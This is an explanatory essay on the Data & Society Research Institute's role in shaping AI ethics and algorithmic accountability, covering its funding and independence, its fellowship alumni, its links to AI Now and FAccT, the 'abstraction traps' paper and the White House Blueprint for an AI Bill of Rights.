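# Data & Society's influence on AI ethics and algorithmic fairness

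## What Data & Society is and the field it entered in 2014

The Data & Society Research Institute, or Data & Society, is a nonprofit in New York that studies how data-driven technology, automation and artificial intelligence affect people's lives. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, and it opened in 2014. Its researchers call their approach sociotechnical, meaning that they treat a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it as one system. The institute has worked for more than a decade in the area now called AI ethics, algorithmic fairness and algorithmic accountability. The extent of its influence on that area is hard to establish because most accounts come from the institute itself, its board and its funders.

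boyd was president of the board until 2022, left the board in 2023 and is now an adviser, according to the profile page Data & Society's *danah boyd*. Janet Haven has been executive director since 2017. Haven had spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network of the financier George Soros, before joining the institute as director of programs and strategy. When Data & Society announced the appointment, Haven said the aim was to "build a field of actors" who would bring privacy, accountability, equity and fairness into the development of technology. Foundations call this field-building: creating the people, meetings, shared concepts and funding that a new area of research needs.

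The institute publishes reports, policy briefs and toolkits, comments on proposed rules, and holds public events. Data & Society's *Annual Report* (2026) lists, for 2025, a statement to a congressional committee on the government's use of AI, a comment to the Food and Drug Administration on mental-health chatbots, and a four-part public series with the New York Public Library. It also lists 46 staff and researchers and eight board members. Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026) show revenue of $6.6 million and expenses of $6.7 million for the year to 31 May 2025, with net assets of $10.0 million. Revenue was higher in the year to May 2018, at $7.2 million, up from $1.4 million in the year to May 2014, according to tax filings compiled in *Data & Society* by the conservative website InfluenceWatch.

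### Fairness and accountability

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, often by comparing error rates or selection rates between groups. This comparison is harder than it sounds. In an invented example, a court uses software to label 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B as high or low risk, then waits to see who reoffends.

| | Group A | Group B |
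|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk people who reoffended | 30 | 15 |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Low-risk people who reoffended | 10 | 15 |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, since 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low risk do. By that measure the software is fair. But among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly labelled 20 of 60 in group A as high risk (33%) and 10 of 70 in group B (14%), so this mistake was more than twice as likely in group A. The opposite mistake also favoured group B, where half of reoffenders were labelled low risk, compared with a quarter in group A. The court could even out the wrongful high-risk labels by using a different cut-off for each group, but then "high risk" would no longer mean the same thing for both.

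Algorithmic accountability means assigning responsibility for the harm an automated system does, in this case to those 20 people, and giving someone the power to demand answers and remedies. The vendor wrote the software, the court bought it and the judge relied on it, so each can blame the others. A defendant who cannot find out how the software produced the score has little basis for an appeal.

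### The field before 2014

Researchers had taken up both subjects before the institute opened. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a paper on bias in computer systems. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists, several of them at Microsoft, published a mathematical treatment of fairness that, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), arguably started the field of algorithmic fairness. New York University held a conference called Governing Algorithms in May 2013, and its Information Law Institute followed up with the *Algorithms and Accountability Conference* (2015).

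An early user of the phrase "algorithmic accountability" was Nicholas Diakopoulos, then a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In *Rage against the algorithms* (2013), an October guest post on the blog mathbabe, Diakopoulos argued that the way to find software's biases is to reverse engineer it. The full report that followed, *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013), sorted the decisions that algorithms make into ranking, classifying, associating and filtering. It showed reporters how to vary the inputs to a system they cannot open, record the outputs and infer the rule. It also explained the trade-off between two kinds of error. If YouTube's copyright filter is tuned to catch more infringing videos, it will also block more lawful ones, so whoever tunes it decides which users are affected by the mistakes. Diakopoulos presented an early version at Columbia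 in December 2013 and signed the report that month, though Columbia's catalogue dates it to 2014.

Computer scientists were organising separately. At the 2014 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt ran a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, a forerunner of FAccT, now the field's main research meeting. One of its talks is available as an essay, Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. Journalists had also adopted the vocabulary. Slides from the Online News Association's October 2014 conference, ONA (2014), cover how to teach reporters "algorithmic accountability" and cite work by Christian Sandvig and colleagues on auditing internet platforms for discrimination.

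### The two accountability primers

On 17 March 2014, Data & Society, NYU's Information Law Institute and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a conference in New York called *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"*. The White House office co-hosted two others, with MIT and Berkeley, during a 90-day review of big data. The New York conference was organised by boyd, with help from Nissenbaum, Geoffrey Bowker and Kate Crawford. On its event page, Data & Society credits the discussions at its own conference with helping to inform the White House's final report.

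Algorithmic accountability was one of six workshop topics, and Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd (2014) wrote a six-page primer for that workshop. *Algorithmic Accountability* begins by describing accountability as "fundamentally about checks and balances to power", and the rest is mostly questions about three cases. In the first, police in Philadelphia and Baltimore had adopted software that predicted which parolees would commit murder, and used it to decide how closely to supervise them. In the primer's example, a man with a simple drug conviction could be supervised as closely as a violent offender because of his age, his sex and the timing of his offences. The second case was about search engines and news feeds, and included a lawsuit by Bettina Wulff, wife of a former German president, over false associations in Google's results. In the third, an insurer that is not allowed to discriminate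 by race uses software that infers race from other data, and nobody notices because nobody tests for it.

The primer asks whether blaming "an algorithm" lets an organisation avoid blame for its own practices. Perhaps algorithms "are being fetishized", Rosenblat and colleagues wrote, and people should hold institutions accountable for outcomes whatever methods they use. Diakopoulos had already told reporters to look for the human choices inside an algorithm. Rosenblat and colleagues went further and suggested that the algorithm might be the wrong target. They also asked for methods "other than reverse engineering", the technique at the centre of Diakopoulos's report. The primer has no list of references, so it is unclear whether they had read that report.

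Caplan, Donovan and colleagues prepared a second primer, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018), for a briefing by the progressive caucus in Congress. It defined algorithmic accountability as assigning responsibility for harm when algorithmic decisions have discriminatory and inequitable results. Its main example was COMPAS, a tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, could show that the tool predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants. But the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that the tool was more likely to wrongly label black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. The invented court example above has the same pattern.

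The primer concluded from the dispute that Northpointe could choose its own definition of algorithmic bias because there was no standard one, and that there was no mechanism for holding anyone to any definition. Independent auditors had been detecting discrimination in finance since the 1970s, but nobody had agreed on standards for auditing algorithms. This part of the argument is more convincing than the primer's explanation of the discriminatory results, which it attributed to biased training data, chiefly the higher arrest rate of black people. Biased arrest records can produce such results, but in the invented court the gap in wrongful labels would remain even if the records were perfectly accurate, because the two groups reoffend at different rates.

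Data & Society's 2018 primer, *Algorithmic Accountability*, takes much of its material from outside the institute and credits the sources. The image of the black box comes from Frank Pasquale, and the three reasons why algorithms are opaque come from Jenna Burrell. Safiya Noble supplied a definition of "technological redlining" written for the primer. The institute also had earlier work of its own to draw on. Angèle Christin, Rosenblat and boyd had written about predictive algorithms in courts in 2015, the year before ProPublica's investigation.

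Data & Society spread the term "algorithmic accountability" but did not coin it. In 2013 Diakopoulos was writing mainly for journalists who wanted to investigate software. The institute brought the phrase to White House officials and then to members of Congress, and shifted its emphasis from investigation towards standards and enforcement. ROTEL's *What is Algorithmic Accountability?*, a chapter in an open textbook, appears to reproduce the primer's closing section, which says an accountable system needs "a mechanism for redress". This is evidence that people read the primer, but not that any official adopted a rule because of either document.

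### Money and independence

Data & Society's funder list includes only Microsoft for 2013. For 2014, it includes the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Sloan and Gates foundations, along with the National Science Foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* remarked on the "heavy-weight backers" and noted that MacArthur money had also supported boyd's doctoral research. It said the "hard part" would be to deliver good work and show impact.

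The MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *Data & Society Research Institute*, lists 14 awards between 2014 and 2024, worth $4.76 million in all. Four grants for general support make up $3.3 million of that, and the foundation's description of the 2016 grant includes "field building" in the institute's work. Some of the rest paid for work outside fairness and accountability, including the largest early grant, $875,000 in 2014 for work on privacy and trust in young people's online learning. A $400,000 grant the same year was closer to the subject and paid for research on software used in place of human managers' judgement. The Ford Foundation gave $100,000 in November 2014 to bring civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers together.

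Critics have focused on the institute's ties to Microsoft. In the Intercept article, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to prevent laws that would restrict their products, and that universities and institutes made the effort more credible. Ochigame's examples included the AI Now Institute at New York University and Data & Society, which Ochigame described as directed by a Microsoft researcher and started with a Microsoft grant. The description was partly out of date. By December 2019, Haven had been executive director for two years, although boyd still presided over the board. Truthdig's *The Farce of Microsoft's Anti-Racism and the Capture of Academia* went further, charging that boyd founded the institute "exclusively with Microsoft money" and stayed silent about the company's work for police and prisons. The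 funder list supports the word "exclusively" only for 2013.

Data & Society says in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* that Microsoft's last grant came in 2017, that it has had a formal gift acceptance policy since January 2020, and that it publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000. These are real safeguards, but they have some gaps. The published list identifies some donors only as "Anonymous", one of them as late as 2022. The institute says it always knows who its donors are, but outsiders cannot check for conflicts. After 2017, it also received money with corporate links from the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft and four other technology companies founded, and from a technology-ethics laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame. And boyd kept her Microsoft post throughout her time as board president, which continued for five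 years after the company's final grant. She now also holds a chair at Cornell, the only affiliation she gives in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026).

Neither critic shows that any of this changed what the institute published. The 2014 primer's example of an algorithm with great social benefits is a medical tool from Microsoft Research, while its troubling examples involve Google, Yahoo, Facebook and the retailer Staples. That is suggestive, but six pages are too few to prove a pattern. The institute's recent work is openly hostile to the industry. Data & Society's *Organizational Strategy* (2025), for example, refers to shifting power away from "tech oligarchs". Corporate capture therefore seems unlikely today, but this is weak evidence about the years when Microsoft was funding the institute. The institute now depends on a few large donors,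 three of which supplied 64% of its revenue in the year to May 2025, up from 46% the year before.

InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, also criticizes the institute, calling it left-of-center and accusing it of promoting censorship of online speech and applying critical race theory to technology.

### Three routes of influence

An institute like Data & Society can shape a field when its fellows and staff carry their work to universities, companies and government, when other researchers take up its terms and methods, and when laws or official guidance adopt its recommendations. Data & Society claims all three kinds of influence. Its *Annual Report 2023* credits its research with having "helped to meaningfully change the terms of the debate" about automated technologies. Outsiders sometimes agree, but the institute often chooses where their praise appears.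 Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, calls it "one of the important organizations that you want at the table" on the institute's *Our Supporters* page, which solicits donations.

Data & Society's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which can be much smaller than the list of things it took part in suggests. Without the institute, Diakopoulos would still have written the accountability report, and Barocas and Hardt would probably still have held their workshop. The White House review already had conferences at MIT and Berkeley, and NYU, which co-hosted the one in New York, had run its own meeting on algorithms the year before. Funders could also support other organizations. According to a Knight Foundation evaluation (2022), a single initiative at MIT and Harvard gave about $23 million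 to 39 grantees working on the ethics and governance of AI between 2017 and 2022. That is nearly five times what MacArthur gave Data & Society in a decade.

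## The people it trained and its ties to AI Now

At Data & Society's tenth-anniversary event, in September 2024, boyd gave a talk called "Creating a Field". The institute's most direct attempt to create one was a fellowship programme, which began in summer 2014. Several former fellows and researchers are now prominent in the study of AI's social effects. But an institute that picks talented people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, so what they had done before they arrived matters.

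### How the fellowships worked

For its first class, Data & Society asked applicants to list what they needed, such as a stipend, technical resources or access to specific people. By 2017 it had standard terms. *Fellows Program* (2016), its call for the fourth class, sought 8 to 12 fellows for ten months. Fellows would receive $12,500 if they came to the office one day a week or $25,000 if they came two, with up to $5,000 more for project costs. Each would pursue their own project, join a monthly reading group and attend a weekly networking hour. The institute discouraged applications from anyone who wanted a year of "focused, independent research".

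Postdoctoral scholars applied separately and worked inside the research team. Together with the fellows and in-house researchers, they made up a group of about 35, which the institute described as the core of its field-building. Affiliates had a looser connection to the institute and worked elsewhere. Data & Society's *Past Advisors and Affiliates* lists their institutions, including Stanford, Rutgers, the University of Toronto and several parts of New York University.

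Few people could live in New York on $25,000, so most fellows probably had another income. The programme gave them time, colleagues and an audience, which are useful to someone who already has a career but provide little training. Later calls were explicitly for established scholars. Data & Society's *Faculty Fellow* (2018) advertised two or three places for faculty, alongside fellowships for artists and for people from other organisations. For 2021–22, Data & Society's *Call for 2020-2021 Faculty Fellows* offered two places to academics at least two years past their doctorate, with a record of research on race and technology. The next year's call, *Data & Society Call for 2022-2023 faculty fellows* (Burrell, 2021), came from Jenna Burrell, whose work the 2018 primer had drawn on, and again offered two places, this time for work on race, technology and the state.

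### Fellows and staff before and after

The first class of fellows included people who already held senior posts. Anthony Townsend, a senior research scientist at New York University's Rudin Center for Transportation, planned to study how local governments use new data about cities (Data & Society, 2014). Mark Latonero was research director of a centre at the University of Southern California, which reported his fellowship as staff news (USC, 2014). The fellowship did not start either man's career, though it may have changed what they worked on. Latonero later led the institute's work on human rights.

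Karen Levy had just earned a doctorate but had already done her important work, a three-year study of how trucking companies track their drivers. In March 2015 the New York Times described her as a Data & Society fellow who had recently completed the study, in a passage quoted in Data & Society's *Press & Announcements*. The fellowship programme was less than a year old at the time, so most of the study must have been done before she became a fellow. Levy later joined the Cornell faculty and wrote a book on the same subject.

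The institute is more likely to have changed the direction of Angèle Christin's work. Christin finished a joint doctorate at Princeton and the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris in 2014, and Data & Society (2015) announced the fellowship the following March. Christin's dissertation covered audience measurement and algorithms in web journalism, according to a copy of the announcement in Haverford College's *Does data have implicit consequences*. In 2015 Christin wrote a paper on predictive algorithms in courts with Rosenblat and boyd, both from the institute, and in 2017 Christin published a comparison of how journalists and courts use algorithms. The move from newsrooms to courts coincided with the fellowship, but Christin was already studying algorithms in the workplace and might have turned to courts anyway.

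The institute has a stronger claim to have trained its junior staff. Madeleine Clare Elish worked there as a researcher while still a doctoral student in anthropology at Columbia. In 2016 Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The person protects the system and its maker by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea during several years at the institute before leaving for Google, and it is now common in writing about accountability.

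Andrew Selbst's history is closer to Levy's. Before arriving as a postdoctoral scholar, Selbst had co-written "Big Data's Disparate Impact," one of the most cited legal articles on algorithmic discrimination, with Solon Barocas. Selbst later became a law professor at UCLA. Joan Donovan, a co-author of the 2018 primer, moved to Harvard's Shorenstein Center and advised members of Congress on manipulated audio and video, as Etulain, Barry and Horváth describe in their evaluation of the Harvard and MIT initiative on AI ethics. The institute continued to publish Donovan's work and issued two reports in September 2019. Zara Rahman, a former fellow, wrote *Machine Readable Me*, a book about how technology shapes identity, and spoke at the anniversary event.

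People also came to Data & Society from other programmes. Ania Calderon was a 2019–20 fellow at Assembly, a Harvard and MIT programme for people from industry, government and universities. Calderon told Etulain and colleagues that working in a mixed team there had led to a new career as managing director of Data & Society. Harvard and MIT can take some credit for Calderon's work at Data & Society if Data & Society can take credit for Donovan's later work at Harvard.

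Few of these careers depended on the institute from the start. It was better at finding people early and introducing them to one another. This still helped a field whose members came from law, sociology, anthropology and computer science and had few shared meetings.

The current version of the programme also recruits people with established posts. On 7 October 2026, the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive policy institute, announced three residents it will host with Data & Society. They are the fourth group in its Good Life Residency and will study how public policy should shape investment in generative AI. Advait Arun works on capital markets at the Center for Public Enterprise, Danica Yu is a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation, and Matthew Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute. The two hosts already had close ties through Felicia Wong, Roosevelt's previous president,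 who was an adviser to Data & Society. The residents' focus on who pays for AI systems and on what terms is a larger change, since the early fellows mostly studied how data-driven systems affect people.

### The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society

In 2014, Data & Society began running the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society with money from the National Science Foundation. Its leaders were boyd, Crawford, Nissenbaum and Bowker, who also organised the 2014 conference on big data. The council's members came from law, philosophy, computer science and the social sciences, and they considered how research ethics should change when scientists reuse existing records instead of recruiting volunteers.

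The Common Rule, which governs American research on human subjects, was designed mainly for medical and behavioural studies and treats data that is already public as low risk. The council objected that public datasets can do harm when combined. In 2014, for example, an analyst matched New York's published taxi records with dated photographs of celebrities getting into cabs, and worked out where they had gone and what they had paid. When the government proposed revising the Common Rule in 2015, the council argued against excluding research on public data from ethical review. In the council's 2016 white paper, Jacob Metcalf, Emily Keller and boyd also called for ethics teaching in data science and closer ties between the disciplines.

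The council had little visible effect on the law. The final rule, published in January 2017, still exempted research that uses publicly available information. The council did more to connect people. Thirteen people associated with it published "Ten Simple Rules for Responsible Big Data Research" in 2017, whose first rule is that data are people and can do harm. They included boyd, Crawford, Barocas, Frank Pasquale and Alondra Nelson. Metcalf stayed at Data & Society and was directing a research programme there in 2024.

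### AI Now

Crawford was the main link between Data & Society and the AI Now Institute. In July 2016 the White House science office and NYU's Information Law Institute hosted a symposium in New York on the near-term social effects of AI. Both had worked with Data & Society on its 2014 conference. Crawford, a Microsoft researcher like boyd, led the symposium with Meredith Whittaker of Google. Elish, by then at Data & Society, helped them write the report that followed.

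A second symposium, in July 2017, filled all 299 public places and had a waiting list of 390, according to figures AI Now gave its funders, which Etulain and colleagues reproduce. Google hosted viewing parties in its American and British offices. In November 2017 Crawford and Whittaker launched AI Now as an institute at New York University.

The two institutes shared people, partners and at least one funder, the Harvard and MIT initiative. But AI Now grew out of a White House event, had its own founders and began inside a university, so it was not an offshoot of Data & Society. Crawford had also been working on these questions for years. At most, Data & Society's early conference and council helped bring together a group from which AI Now later drew.

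Their aims then diverged. AI Now, which has since become independent of the university, made specific demands of government early on. In its 2017 report, it called for public agencies to stop using "black box" systems in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, and in 2018 it published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments. Whittaker and AI Now's current directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 and 2022. By 2023 AI Now argued that the main problem was the concentration of power in a few companies, and it had grown sceptical of audits. Data & Society focused more on detailed studies of how people live and work with technology, and on making audits and assessments work. The gap has since narrowed. Data & Society's 2025 strategy, which refers to "tech oligarchs", and its new residency on AI finance are both close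 to AI Now's concerns.

### The FAccT conference

FAccT grew out of Barocas and Hardt's workshop. Data & Society did not found it but knew the organisers early. In August 2014 Data & Society and Barocas, then an independent researcher, joined a letter from the New America Foundation's Open Technology Institute to the Federal Trade Commission. A $166,714 grant from the Harvard and MIT initiative let the organisers turn the workshop from an annual session attached to machine-learning meetings into a separate conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery, as they told Etulain and colleagues.

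Data & Society became more important to the conference later. Its researcher Meg Young was general co-chair in 2024, and Emnet Tafesse was the organisers' representative for diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Data & Society's *Contributions to the Field* (2024). The same page lists three papers at that year's conference with authors from the institute, one of which won a best-paper award in its category. The dataset behind *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) contains 942 FAccT papers from 2018 to July 2025, or about 118 per conference. Three papers would be 2.5% of an average year's total, which is a good share for one small institute but too few to set the conference's direction by volume alone.

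The field's early research also did not look much like Data & Society's. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, sorting them by topic and mapping which papers cited one another. It was not designed to rank institutions. It found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness dominated and had displaced discussion of policy and governance. Accountability became a more common topic over the four years. This may reflect the spread of the institute's concerns, but AI Now, law schools and many others were promoting the same concerns.

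Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written or reviewed papers for the conference or helped organise it, and many who replied were uneasy about its ties to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the answers may come mostly from those with strong opinions.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) made the case against industry in much more detail. Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI had all sponsored the 2021 conference, as had foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which also fund Data & Society. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology companies.

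Their main example was a 2021 paper on Pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University audited the software and found that it met the US "four-fifths" guideline, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including the chief executive. The lead researcher sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

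Young and colleagues acknowledged that the paper disclosed these arrangements but argued that disclosure was not enough, because the company had chosen the definition of fairness and because the paper's authors would probably not have submitted an unfavourable result. The first point is harder to answer, since an audit can be accurate and still mislead if the company being audited picks the test. The second is speculation about this audit, though in medicine, studies funded by drug companies do favour the sponsor more often. The critics also disclosed interests of their own. Young had recently been an intern at Microsoft Research, and she and her colleagues knew the founder of a competitor to Pymetrics.

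In a paper criticising the FAccT conference, Young and co-authors called for a public registry of research funding, open debates in the main programme and far more places for activists and people whom algorithms had harmed. Young was at Cornell Tech when the paper appeared, and two years later was helping to organise the conference from Data & Society. The institute gave Young a base for that work, but Young had formed the criticism elsewhere.

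### An outside evaluation

The Miami Foundation, which managed the money for the Harvard and MIT initiative, hired the consultancy Caribou Digital to assess the initiative. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents and conducted 30 interviews for the assessment, which provides some rare outside evidence about Data & Society. They put Data & Society in a group of five think tanks and research organisations that together received 5% of the funding.

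| Recipient | Grant | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | $8,314,773 | 35.6% |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | 26.4% |
| Shorenstein Center, Harvard | $700,000 | 3.0% |
| AI Now | $662,000 | 2.8% |
| Data & Society | $200,000 | 0.9% |
| FAccT, through Cornell | $166,714 | 0.7% |

Data & Society's grant was less than 3% of its revenue for the year to May 2018, so the evaluation covers a small part of what it did. Most of the evidence about the institute comes from an interim report that it wrote in December 2017. The report describes a Spotify developer who heard the institute's researchers at a conference and realised for the first time that machine-learning systems like his might discriminate against minorities. It also says that the institute advised French policymakers on AI. A third example, which is easier to check, is that the British government cited Data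 & Society's work in its 2021 response to a House of Lords committee on AI. The citation shows that officials knew of the work, but it may not have changed their decisions.

The evaluators placed Data & Society among the grantees that had informed governments, but did not link any specific policy change to it. AI Now did better on changing policy, having reported that Canada's government proposed to require impact assessments for automated decisions, though this was also a grantee's account of its own success. Of the 30 interviews, 25 were with grantees, and only 8 of the 37 organisations that received a survey completed it. The evaluators left Data & Society out of their analysis of lasting effects because it had existed before the initiative and did not depend on its money.

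Some of the credit they do give is doubtful. They list Sepsis Watch, an app that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, as a Data & Society product, but Duke University's health system developed the app, and Elish studied how its staff used it. They also count Elish's paper on moral crumple zones, which they date to 2019, among the initiative's results, but Elish had presented a version in 2016, before the initiative made any grants.

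## The "abstraction traps" paper and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The easiest idea to trace from this network is a warning to computer scientists. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that researchers on algorithmic fairness were looking for fairness in the wrong place. Computer scientists learn early to practise abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Most fairness research had done the same, adjusting a model, its inputs and its outputs until they met some measure of fairness.

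"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems," by Selbst and colleagues, argues that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and employers, and that software cannot be fair on its own. The paper describes five "traps," or mistakes that follow from forgetting this. Two of its five authors later brought the idea into government when they worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

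### One risk score, five traps

Many American courts use a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. A judge sees the score and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention. Selbst and colleagues return to this example throughout their paper.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A vendor may promise that its score treats two racial groups alike, but a judge decides whom to detain. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each group. If the judge follows every recommendation for group A but releases 10 of the 30 in group B, the detention rates are 30% and 20%, even though the scores still treat the groups alike. Finding this disparity requires studying the judge's decisions as well as the software.

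The portability trap is moving a tool to a social setting where it may mislead or do harm. Programmers prize reusable code, and the same method can sort job applicants, borrowers or defendants. But mistakes have different consequences in each setting. An employer who wrongly shortlists an applicant wastes an interview, while a court that wrongly labels someone high risk may keep that person in jail. Even two court districts may differ too much to share a tool.

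The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica each had a reasonable measure, and there was no mathematical way to choose between them. How people reach a decision also matters legally. An employer may fire someone for poor work but not for their race, although the person loses the same job either way. A defendant may likewise need a hearing to challenge errors in the data, even if error rates are equal. Code also fixes one answer to what fairness requires, while people continue to argue about it and change their minds.

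The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's role in their work. If a questionnaire asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, defendants have a reason to lie, and the predictions get worse. A county could adopt a score to release more people and then, after an election, use it to detain more.

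The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer involves technology. To jail fewer people before trial, for example, a state could presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime instead of using a risk score. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise designers to take the traps in reverse order, so that they ask whether to build a tool before asking how. If the law already requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's did for sentencing, designers should go on to the other four traps.

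The framing trap is the most useful of the five because researchers can check for it by comparing scores with outcomes. The solutionism trap gives less guidance. Selbst and colleagues accept that judges who don't use scores are biased too, so a designer who declines to build a flawed tool leaves a flawed process in place. They tell designers to compare the tool with the existing process, but don't say how much better the tool must be to justify its risks.

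### The authors and their sources

Only Selbst and boyd gave Data & Society as an affiliation, and boyd also listed Microsoft Research. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, had been a fellow of the institute a few years earlier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, and Janet Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton, listed only their universities. The acknowledgements thank Barocas, Elish and Levy, all of whom had worked with the institute. The National Science Foundation and Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, funded the work.

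The paper was partly self-criticism. In 2015 Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and three others had turned the four-fifths guideline on hiring into a formal measure of bias. The 2019 paper cites this as an example of formalisation and says that it is wrong to reduce the law to the 80% threshold. Courts go on to ask whether a test is related to the job and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. The computer scientists had begun to change their minds before they worked with a lawyer and two social scientists on the 2019 paper, though that collaboration may also have influenced them. In a 2016 paper with Carlos Scheidegger, they argued that fairness measures depend on assumptions about the world.

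The argument was much older. Selbst and colleagues said they were echoing critics of an earlier wave of AI, including Lucy Suchman and Phil Agre, and they took their remedies from sociologists of technology. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, noted that scholars in several fields had long argued that technology cannot solve every social problem. Most technologists had ignored them until the scandals of the late 2010s. Other researchers were criticising fairness research on similar grounds in 2018, so the argument would have reached the field anyway. Selbst and colleagues, two of whom were respected computer scientists, gave it five memorable names and presented it at a computing conference.

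### Easier to cite than to apply

Other researchers began using the traps' names. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) used the framing trap to criticize researchers who treat fairness as something gained by giving up accuracy. It argued that they leave social relations out of their calculations, and that presenting the problem as one mathematics can solve gives their work undeserved authority. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) applied the same warning to search engines and recommendation software. It pointed out that sexism and anti-Black racism can both appear in an equation as unfairness between groups, but that they have different legal and social histories, and a remedy for one may not suit the other.

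Both papers use the traps to criticize research, which is easier than using them to build something. Selbst and colleagues partly conceded this difficulty, writing that designing for every social circumstance is "an overwhelming and impossible task" and that many researchers have no chance to work with experts on courts or hiring. They suggested that designers instead include at least one social element in the model, such as the judge's likely response, and state plainly what the fairness guarantee leaves out. This advice is practical, but a designer who follows it could still produce a harmful tool.

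*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) found that an "actionable understanding" of how abstraction causes harm was still elusive six years after the traps paper. It also defended abstraction, since a caseworker in an employment office cannot know everything a data scientist knows, and the two need simplified descriptions to work together. The problem is leaving out the wrong things. The paper proposed examining a system at four levels: the algorithm, daily operations, the organisation and the surrounding institutions. It tried this on the tender for software that recommends jobs to unemployed people, and traced how omissions at one level caused trouble at others. This is closer to a method than the original traps, and a public agency could use it before signing a contract. But the trial only analysed a document, so it cannot establish that the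 method prevents harm.

### From the paper to the White House

Venkatasubramanian spent 15 months as an adviser to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Brown University (2022), where he had become a professor. Friedler was the office's assistant director for data and democracy, and Brookings (2022) introduced her at a December event as leading the office's policy on AI and society. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former Data & Society board member, was the office's deputy director for science and society and its acting head for part of 2022.

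In October 2022 the office published the Blueprint. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, announced five protections to which they said everyone in America should be entitled:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over how others use data about them.
- People should know when a system is in use and how it affects them.
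- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix problems.

A technical companion explained how to put the Blueprint's principles into practice. None of it was binding, as Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* noted, so it gave nobody a new right to sue.

Several passages in the companion resemble the traps paper. The companion says tests should account for the people who operate a system, which is the remedy for the framing trap. It calls for testing under conditions close to actual use, and for testing again when a system moves somewhere different, which guards against the portability trap. It also recommends comparing a system with the human process it would replace and allows for not deploying it at all, as Selbst and colleagues had urged. The paper may have influenced these passages, since two of its authors worked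 on the Blueprint. But careful engineers and medical device regulators also test products under realistic conditions, so the similarities do not prove that the ideas came from the paper.

The Blueprint departs from the paper in one respect. Nelson and colleagues invited project managers to use it "as a checklist" for any new AI product, but Selbst and colleagues had warned against such portable solutions. A government document for the whole economy can hardly avoid being portable, though, and the companion's advice to test each use separately reduces the problem.

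Many others contributed to the Blueprint. Nelson and colleagues said they had heard from hundreds of people, including workers, high school students, executives and civil servants. The White House's *Listening to the American People* describes six panel discussions with partners that included the Center for American Progress, New America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Friedler told the Brookings audience, "We are not really breaking new ground", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

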